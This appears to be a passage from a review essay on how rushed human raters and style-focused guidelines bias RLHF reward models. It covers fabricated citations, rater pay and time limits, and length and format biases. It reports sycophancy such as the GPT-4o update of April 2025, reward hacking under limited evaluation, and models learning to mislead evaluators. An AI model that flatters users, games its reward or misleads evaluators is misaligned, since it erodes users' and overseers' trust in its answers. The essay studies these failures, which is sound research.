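Language models sometimes invent references, and authors copy them into their scientific papers. Researchers can now count these errors at scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

The researchers first looked for each title in an index built from two large databases, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to discard entries that were not academic references and to repair badly extracted titles. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some real works had no match, so the researchers treated the share of unmatched references before the spread of chatbots as ordinary error and attributed the increase since then to language models. This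 method estimates the total number of fake references but does not show which ones are fake.

By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The figure was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of published journal papers in medicine and biology. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

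Peer review removes few invented references. Researchers found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Authors, peer reviewers and journal staff had therefore removed about 15%. They may have recognised even fewer as fake, since authors also cut references for other reasons.

An estimated 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen papers before they appear but are not expected to audit reference lists. The papers they rejected still had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of the papers they accepted, probably because such references tend to occur in papers with other faults.

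An invented title is one of the easiest errors to check because it takes a single search, but a reviewer would have to do many searches to find one. The PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means 0.14 invented references per paper. A reviewer who searched for every title would find a fake in at most one paper out of seven. At half a minute per search, finding each fake would take about three hours. Few unpaid reviewers would keep this up, and those who did would reasonably expect the next title to be real.

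Spot checks do not help much either, because fake references usually make up a small share of a paper's list. Most of the increase has come from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references are unmatched. If one reference in a list of 51 is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

Many invented references probably also look familiar. When the names in an invented reference matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A reviewer who sees a well-known name beside a plausible title has little reason to look up the reference.

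Invented references are less common in papers with many authors. Co-authors may catch one another's mistakes, or small teams may rely more on language models to find references. Authors who cited invented work had published less than comparable authors before 2023, and may have known the literature less well.

Journals could automatically check that cited titles exist, but this would not catch an author who cites a real paper for a claim it does not support. That error is harder to find because a reviewer would have to read the cited paper. Zhao and colleagues did not try to count such errors.

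## What rater guidelines ask for and how much time raters get

Eight minutes of instruction from Wallace and Hayes changed how students revised, so the guidelines that developers give raters should matter too. Several developers have published theirs since 2022, and they generally ask raters to put accuracy above style. They leave most of the checking to the rater's judgement, though, and a rater who wants to check may not have time.

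### Helpfulness, truth and formatting

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from raters' preferences. OpenAI asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. A rater could prefer a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful, just slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, legal advice or a loan application.

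When Ouyang and colleagues collected the training data, however, they had told raters to put helpfulness first. Suppose one answer to a legal question covers everything the user asked but gets a deadline wrong, while another is correct but ignores half the question. A rater would probably choose the complete answer under the training rule and the correct one under the evaluation rule. The paper's detailed instructions come from the evaluation, so they don't reliably show what the reward model learned. The researchers were still looking for ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, and worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones.

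Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave raters looser instructions the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response and largely let them decide what those words meant.

Nvidia's guidelines are more detailed. *HelpSteer* (2023) asked raters to score responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A low correctness score could mean that a response contained a mistake or that it left out something the user asked for. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked raters to compare responses as well as score them, and gave them an order of priority. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) changed several of the rules.

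| Clause | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priority | Following instructions, correctness, formatting, clarity | Overall helpfulness, correctness and completeness, clarity, length, complexity |
| "Much better" because of accuracy | One answer is correct and the other isn't | One answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake |
| "Much better" because of style | Major differences in readability and formatting | Major differences in readability and formatting |
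| Ties | Prefer the shorter answer | Prefer the shorter answer |
| Looking up facts | Raters should search when unsure | Raters may search |

In both versions, following the user's instructions comes before factual accuracy. In one example from the 2024 guidelines, a user wanted a list of four actions that increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters. One answer used capital letters and recommended exercise, which consumes oxygen. The sample justification rates the other answer much better and mentions the capital letters before the false facts about respiration. A rater could have reached the right verdict from the capital letters alone, without knowing any biology.

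The 2025 guidelines ask raters to weigh the overall effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In Nvidia's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first answer, because the user asked about the winner. This rule is sensible, but even a rater who checks everything and follows the guidelines will sometimes reward the answer with more false claims.

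Raters can also call an answer "much better" for its formatting, the same rating they can give when the other answer has a major factual mistake. Wang and colleagues got their best results on a standard test of reward models by multiplying the usual training penalty by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Under that method, a strong preference based on formatting counts as much as one based on accuracy.

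These raters may therefore give weight to formatting partly because they are following the guidelines. Guidelines cannot explain why bold text helps a model on arena websites, where visitors vote as they like.

### Permission to check is not a duty to check

In its expanded instructions, Anthropic asked raters to fact-check the model when it made plausible claims about something specific. It warned them that the model often made up statistics and websites, and told them to be very careful not to reward false statements. Yet Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and found that raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, even though one click would have shown that a link was dead.

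Raters may not have read the request. The basic instructions appeared in a pop-up window, but the expanded ones were on a separate page. The researchers do not report how often raters preferred dead links, so this case shows only that a written request can fail.

Anthropic also told raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if both answers had serious problems. The researchers left comparisons with the weakest level of preference out of the dataset, so raters could use these buttons to avoid rewarding either answer. This method protects the reward model only when a rater notices the problems.

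Nvidia's 2024 rule that raters should search when unsure has a similar weakness, because raters may not doubt a fluent false claim. The 2025 wording is weaker still, since it says only that raters "may" use a search engine, although Wang and colleagues describe them as encouraged to check facts online. Raters must also leave the links they used for fact-checking out of their written reasons, so those reasons give no direct evidence of whether a rater looked anything up.

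The same guidelines tell raters to flag and skip prompts that ask for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice or require knowledge of events after July 2024. This spares raters from judging questions they may not be qualified to answer, but the dataset therefore gives a reward model little training in fields where false claims can be especially harmful.

Researchers sometimes deliberately forbid raters to check facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They collected 1,330 comparisons on 266 common misconceptions, asking crowdworkers to choose the better response without consulting outside sources. The results show what people prefer when they rely on their own knowledge, but don't show how well raters do with a search engine and enough time.

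### What contractors and their raters report

Commercial guidelines are harder to find, because many raters work for contractors and sign confidentiality agreements. Journalists and unions have uncovered parts of them.

Google originally told people rating its Gemini chatbot's answers to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics, Android Authority reported, citing a TechCrunch investigation. In late 2024, Google began encouraging raters to judge the parts they understood instead, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Raters who don't understand the chemistry in an answer can still judge its grammar, layout and tone, so the change probably gives those qualities more influence over their ratings.

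Raters also have to judge what a model will say and how it says it. The magazine Inc. obtained safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to help train models such as Claude. According to Futurism's summary, Surge last updated the document in July 2024, and it covers medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence. OpenAI's rating form for InstructGPT asked whether an output expressed a moral judgement, which a rater can usually answer just by reading the output.

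Outlier, a platform for freelance AI trainers, recruits writers to give feedback on "clarity, tone, and correctness". Its website advertises average pay of $25 an hour, but Partika, who rates answers for Outlier, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid between $17 and $20. She usually works in 30-minute blocks and uses a rubric. For a cover letter, she checks that it includes the experience listed in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. She can check this from the text in front of her, but users also ask about literature, mathematics and health.

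The Guardian interviewed people who rated Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. Tangermann summarises the interviews in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* but does not say how many were conducted. Raters earned $16 to $21 an hour and described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. Some had to verify answers on subjects outside their expertise, including medicine. One felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

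Google replied that outside feedback from raters helps it measure how well its systems work, but does not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, errors that raters miss would mainly make Google's products look more accurate than they are. Those missed errors could still influence later models indirectly, because a company bases its decisions about what to improve partly on such measurements.

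Workers at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, had earlier complained to Bloomberg about low pay and being rushed. They reviewed answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour.

The union report has more systematic evidence. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Both organisations also campaign on the issues they studied. The sample includes people who rate search results or moderate content, so the percentages do not describe preference raters alone.

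Of those surveyed, 69% had jobs with an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping prevents careless labels, but it probably removes long and difficult answers more often than easy ones.

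Only 14% said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 15% called their training highly effective. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97% accuracy with guidance that did not cover the range of answers that came up each day.

The median wage was $15 an hour, and some workers said they received no pay for time beyond the estimate. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Spending ten minutes on it would still earn five minutes' pay, so any extra checking would be unpaid. At the survey's median wage, those ten minutes would earn $1.25, or $7.50 an hour.

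A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule, under which a task expires at its time limit and pays nothing. A careful rater who runs slightly over would go unpaid, and the developer would not get the rating.

### How many seconds each claim gets

A simple calculation shows how little checking a time limit allows. If a rater has T seconds to read W words at 240 words a minute and check n claims, the time left for each claim is

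(T − 60W/240) / n.

Suppose a rater compares two 500-word answers, each containing 20 claims. Reading the 1,000 words takes 250 seconds, and there are 40 claims to check. The last column of the table also includes time for writing. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters are expected to write at least 50 words on each response and another 10 on the preference, or 110 in all, which takes five and a half minutes at 20 words a minute.

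| Time limit | Left after reading | Per claim | Per claim after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 seconds | 1 second | None |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes 50 seconds | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 25 minutes 50 seconds | 39 seconds | About 30 seconds |

Sixteen seconds per claim is only slightly more than the MUCH annotators spent, and it is rarely enough to find a source. If a proper search takes two minutes, a rater who writes nothing can check five of the 40 claims within a 15-minute limit and 12 within a 30-minute limit.

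Checking all 40 claims at two minutes each would take 84 minutes, including the reading. At $15 an hour, that is about $21 in wages for one rater's verdict on one pair, compared with $3.75 for a 15-minute task. Collecting at least three verdicts on each pair, as Nvidia does, would raise the cost to at least $63.

Some raters will need less time than this. They may already know that many of the claims are true, and they need to check a claim only once when both answers make it. They also save time by skimming. But the calculation leaves out the prompt and any earlier conversation, which in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 2,600 characters and would take roughly two minutes to read. Raters on that project also score each response on five scales and tick boxes for specific faults.

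One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task, and a former Outlier worker recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a response the length of an essay. A rater who has five minutes to compare two long answers effectively has to judge them by reading alone, whatever the guidelines say about accuracy.

### Whether different instructions produce different labels

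The contents of rater guidelines are much better documented than their effects. To measure the effect of a clause, researchers would have to have two randomly assigned groups of raters judge the same answers, with the clause in only one group's guidelines. The developers' papers do not report such a test. The developers changed the guidelines between projects, but they also changed the raters, prompts and models.

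Guidelines can change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs when raters found them confusing and when the researchers' aims became clearer. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), which involved about 1,000 raters, Nvidia and its contractor clarified unusual cases as the work went on, such as how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear. Ratings in the same dataset may therefore follow slightly different rules.

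Detailed guidelines do not guarantee that raters agree. The raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted kappa of only 0.489, which rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues filtered out outliers and pairs without a clear winner. Raters had instructions to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter answer in a tie, but each rater had to decide which words were unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues still found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in their HelpSteer2 sample.

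Some evidence suggests that instructions influence what raters consider. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia asked raters judging code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments. These raters mentioned length or detail in 38% of their written reasons, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that instruction, but programming tasks differ from general ones in many other ways. Across the whole dataset, 49% of the reasons contained a word related to correctness. Those words include "complete" and "missing", so a smaller share of the reasons concerned truth, and a rater can write "accurate" without having checked.

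The contractor may also affect the ratings. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and they mostly called one answer clearly better. Translated managed the raters for prompts in other languages, and they gave far more cautious verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier and produced more similar answers. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

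The evidence on pay is also indirect. Anthropic hired some regular raters through Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task, and a similar number through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk group supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues note that these workers took on more work and that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but did not report whether its raters caught more false claims. Across the project, raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

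Experiments on other kinds of review suggest that it is easier to change how much people care about errors than how many they find. Hosking's crowdworkers gave scores that followed errors more closely when they also had to go through a list of errors. But the chatbot learners reported few errors despite a bonus and a textbook, and the benefit of training the BMJ's reviewers had faded after six months. A clause that puts accuracy first may therefore lead raters to give more weight to the errors they notice without helping them notice many more.

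Requiring raters to record a source for each important claim might do more to make them check facts, since they could not comply just by reading the output. A fair test would plant errors in the outputs and vary both the requirement and the time limit, because with 16 seconds per claim, most raters would have to ignore the requirement, skip the task or work unpaid.

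## What a model learns from raters who notice style more than errors

A reward model can learn about an error only if the error changes a rater's choice. Raters notice headings at a glance but miss many false claims, so their choices carry more information about headings than about truth, even if they all care more about truth.

### The effect in a small model

Suppose raters give weight a to style and weight b to accuracy, but notice only a share d of the errors. An error lowers their opinion of an answer by b only if they notice it, so the average reduction is b × d. The reward model therefore ends up with weights of roughly a for style and b × d for accuracy.

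Let x be the effort that training a language model on this reward puts into style and y the effort it puts into accuracy, where "effort" just means how far training shifts the answers in that direction. If each further step costs more than the last, training maximises

a·x + b·d·y − (x² + y²)/2.

A little more style gains a, the value raters place on style, and carries a penalty of x, the effort already spent on it, so the best level of effort is x = a. For accuracy, the best level is y = bd, where b is the value raters place on accuracy and d is the share of errors they notice. With a = 1 and b = 2, raters who notice every error produce a model that puts 1 unit of effort into style and 2 into accuracy. If they notice 30% of errors, effort on accuracy falls to 0.6, and the ratio of accuracy to style falls from 2 to 0.6, even though the raters still care twice as much about accuracy as about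 style.

In this version, style effort stays at 1 because the penalties on style effort and accuracy effort are separate. If training instead uses a fixed amount of effort (x² + y² = 5, the amount it uses at full detection), any effort it takes away from accuracy goes to style.

| Share of errors noticed | Style and accuracy effort, separate costs | Style and accuracy effort, fixed total |
|---|---|---|
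| 100% | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 1.58 and 1.58 |
| 30% | 1 and 0.6 | 1.92 and 1.15 |
| 10% | 1 and 0.2 | 2.19 and 0.44 |

The product bd only approximates the learned weight, which is lower than bd under the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have the same style but one has an error worth 2 points, raters who notice the error choose the correct answer 88% of the time, and the rest choose it half the time. If 30% of raters notice, the correct answer wins 61% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.47, compared with 0.6 from bd.

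The model assumes that style and accuracy contribute separately to a verdict, that they are equally easy to improve, and that the reward model fits the votes well. It also assumes that d is the same for every answer and stays fixed during training. Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Adding bold text is surely easier than getting facts right, and an assertive tone seems to lower d, in which case style earns reward both directly and by lowering d. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) also found that evaluators can make more mistakes on a model's outputs after RLHF than before.

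### An older problem about pay

The reasoning comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when parts of the job are hard to measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested. In the main version of the model, the burden on a worker depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

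Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to stop rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder pays none. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. This result depends on their assumption that people do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

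The closest equivalent in RLHF is to train less hard, so that the model keeps whatever accuracy it started with. But the model then also learns less from the errors that raters did notice. The homeowner also knows what isn't being measured, whereas a developer can't learn this from a small weight on accuracy.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI training. They prove that when resources are limited and an evaluation leaves out some kinds of quality, training puts too little effort into those kinds. They also propose an index of distortion, defined as the weight that drives training divided by the weight the developer wants. In the example above, the index is 1 for style, and for accuracy it equals the detection rate, 0.3. Wang and Huang argue that developers could calculate the index before releasing a model, but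 this would require a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the same raters. The proof also doesn't show how large the distortion is in real systems.

### Harder training can help or harm

RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. If training fully optimizes the reward minus this penalty, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ lets the reward change the model more.

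Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a polished answer with an error or a plain correct one. Polish adds 1 point and an error should subtract 2, but raters notice only 30% of errors, so the reward model subtracts only 0.6. The wrong answer therefore scores 0.4 points higher. The trained model gives it 60% of the time with λ = 1, and training harder by lowering λ to 0.1 raises that to 98%. If raters noticed every error, the correct answer would score 1 point higher, and the harder training would almost eliminate the wrong one. The turning point is when raters notice a share d = a/b of errors, which is 50% here. Below that, harder training makes the model less accurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly splits the reward into a true and a spurious part, and gives an example in which RLHF produces fewer acceptable answers even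 though the reward looked predictive during training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested for this kind of reversal when answers agree with the user. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

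They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where agreeing with the user's mistake received a higher reward than correcting it, choosing from more answers led to more agreement. On the other prompts, it led to more corrections. Corrections received the higher reward on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on which questions users ask and how much the two rewards differ.

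Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement may partly come from raters who share the user's misconception. If so, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they did not test this.

### From a taste for length to a taste for brevity

Results from early RLHF fit the small model well. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three datasets. On one of them, a set of questions and long answers rated by people, training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on that dataset, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two.

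In another experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the ordinary reward model. However, language models judged these comparisons, and they may also have been biased toward longer outputs.

A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first trained a reward model on preference data with no lists in it. The model preferred the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 77.5%. Pairs that differ only in format are rare in ordinary preference data, so a natural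 bias of the same size would probably affect a reward model less.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness, and had people and four reward models choose between the versions. Across five features, the exaggeration had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

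Reward models and people were most alike in their preference for lists. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers had a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. But reward models often chose the vague version of an answer when people did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalise them less in the training data. The small model would predict this, since an answer with no specific claims contains no errors for a rater to notice.

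Newer reward models no longer have a simple preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top one on a widely used benchmark. The test used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer to each with a correct one, which was either left in its original form or padded from about 170 words to 480. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to counteract a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it. Length is easy to count, so developers noticed this bias and could even overcorrect it.

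Other preferences have lasted. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred some wrong answers because the user had suggested them. On questions the models otherwise got right, this happened between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, and 31% of the time for the benchmark leader.

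Undetected errors don't fully explain this last result. These reward models could pick out the right answer when the user made no suggestion, so they must also reward agreement with the user, sometimes more than accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned this from human raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, has also had this problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

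OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then. It calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of changes to memory and data freshness.

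The small model shows how adding a reward could do this. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so thumbs probably have a low d. Suppose, with a and b as before, that the primary signal catches 60% of errors and the thumbs catch 10%. The weights on accuracy are then 1.2 and 0.2, and an equal mixture of the two signals has a weight of 0.7. Pleasing the user still has a weight of 1, so it now counts for more than accuracy. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's problem was excessive agreement in general, not only factual error.)

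OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations also looked good. None of these evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

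### Removing style from a finished reward model

Developers can try to correct a reward model after the ratings have been collected. The simplest method subtracts a length penalty from the reward, much as arenas control for style in their rankings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts trained reward models for five style-related features, including length and the number of paragraphs.

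Fein and colleagues adjust the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They average these activations over padded answers and again over concise ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents length, and they remove the part of each new activation that lies along it. This reduced the length bias, while average accuracy on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction worked for hedging but not for agreement, because removing agreement with mistaken users also removed agreement with users who were right.

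Other researchers change the training data, which shows how much the reward model had learned besides style. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their question-answering data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. On average, conflicts between the model's choices and people's preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but they rose slightly for flattery and lists.

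In the small model, removing style from the reward deletes the a·x term. If effort on style and effort on accuracy are penalized separately, style effort drops to zero and accuracy effort stays at 0.6. If total effort is fixed, all of it moves to accuracy, but only if nothing else earns reward.

Penalizing length can shorten a model's answers as intended and still make them worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the benchmark-leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that hedges add words and reward models tend to score them lower anyway, so the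 model drops them first. The study tested only one small model with one reward model, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that you cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction will help, because training produces answers unlike those in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another.

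Even a perfect correction for style would not reveal errors that no rater noticed. Suppose two answers have the same length and layout, and one contains a false date that every rater missed. The votes split evenly, with or without an adjustment for style. A developer who knew that raters catch 30% of errors could divide the learned weight of 0.6 by 0.3 and get back to 2. But that requires a measured detection rate and some way to tell which answers are accurate, and the votes can't provide either. It also can't work for a kind of error that raters never notice, because the learned weight for that error is zero.

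A reward model starts out as a language model that has already learned many facts, so it may penalise some errors that its raters would miss. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which the question asked for the capital of Italy. The reward for "Rome" fell when the answer went on to call it "The City of Love", a nickname that belongs to Paris. This is a single easy example, though, and if raters don't mark answers down for a kind of error, training on their votes will tend to weaken the model's penalty for it.

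### Checkable rewards and AI judges

Developers increasingly use rewards that don't depend on human votes. When a program tests code or checks a proof, d is close to 1 for whatever the program covers, and headings and flattery can't change the result. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours the wrong answer, the check is badly specified, whereas a reward learned from people may favour a wrong answer because it correctly reproduces their preferences.

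Checks for ordinary prose are harder to write. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines several automated rewards for factual accuracy. One of them, FactGRPO, counts an answer's supported claims and gives almost no weight to relevance, so a model can raise its reward by adding true statements that don't address the question. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, with relevance as the unmeasured part of the job.

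AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers, can easily process a long answer to the end, so they may well catch more errors than hurried raters. But the ratio bd/a also depends on how much they reward style. A judge that catches twice as many errors as a human rater but also gives style twice the weight leaves the ratio at 0.6.

The available comparisons suggest that style and flattery can sway AI judges more than they sway people. In the 2024 formatting study, Zhang and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 both favoured long answers, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those judges are now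 old, and newer ones may do better.

Written principles don't necessarily remove the preference. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a Gemma model to compare answers under the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper's remedy is to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours, which is possible only for behaviours someone has listed.

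*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a principle that AI judges should put factual accuracy ahead of style and length and should not reward a confident tone that hides errors. It also tells judges to treat implausible details as invented and to check whether technical claims are plausible. A judge that follows this advice without looking anything up will probably catch absurd errors and miss plausible ones, as people do.

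## Error lists, rubrics and marking errors in the text

A single verdict mixes what a reviewer noticed with how much the reviewer cared about it. Developers can separate the two by asking reviewers to score each dimension separately, work through a list of error types, or mark each faulty passage with a type and a severity. All three methods make reviewers consider accuracy explicitly, but there is much less evidence that they help reviewers find more false claims.

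### Three ways to judge the ten-claim answer

The 300-word answer from the earlier example has clear headings, and two of its ten claims are false. The other answer is a plain block of text in which every claim is correct.

A rater who scores each dimension separately and misses both errors might give the well-formatted answer 5 out of 5 for format, tone and accuracy. If she finds one error, she might lower accuracy to 3. Another rater might think that one error in ten deserves a 4.

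If she used a list of error types, she would have to mark yes or no for factual errors, which may prompt her to check for them. But she would mark yes whether she had found one error or both.

If she marks passages, she highlights the wrong date and labels it a major factual error. Suppose an answer loses 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, and the plain answer loses 1 point for being hard to read. If she finds even one of the two errors in the well-formatted answer, the plain answer scores higher, even if she would have preferred the well-formatted one in a direct comparison. If she has a 30% chance of finding each error, independently, she finds at least one 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. The other 49% of the time, the well-formatted answer wins by a point.

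Marking therefore lets the developer decide how much an error should count, but the detection rate still limits the result.

The halo effect can persist even when reviewers answer a separate question about each type of error, as it did with Hosking's crowdworkers. Vague questions probably make it worse. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on overall impressions, and gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of one that is too vague. Reviewers who mark errors in the text are less able to rely on an overall impression, because they have to point to the words that are wrong.

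### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a list of 20 error patterns from 68 answers to questions about scientific papers. They then tested the list with ten other scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, answered using sentences retrieved from the papers.

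In a two-hour session, each scientist first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. The scientist then went through 34 questions based on the list. The table shows how many of the ten identified some of the errors at each stage.

| Error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
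| Right idea but wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |

The last column seems to count only people who had not already mentioned the error, which would explain why misinterpretation goes from ten to zero. (The researchers' text names only five of the eight people who found fabricated citation details with the list.)

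Only one scientist set out to check the citations, even though the scientists had written these papers and checking a reference is quick. Another noticed a mistake by chance because it was in their own name. The researchers suggest that the scientists did not know that models often invent citations, and that checking them is a burden in a timed session. The first reason seems more likely, because most of the scientists found the errors later in the same session.

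The researchers counted people rather than errors, and each person judged different answers, so these figures are not detection rates. The researchers also did not report how often the list led someone to mark a correct citation as wrong.

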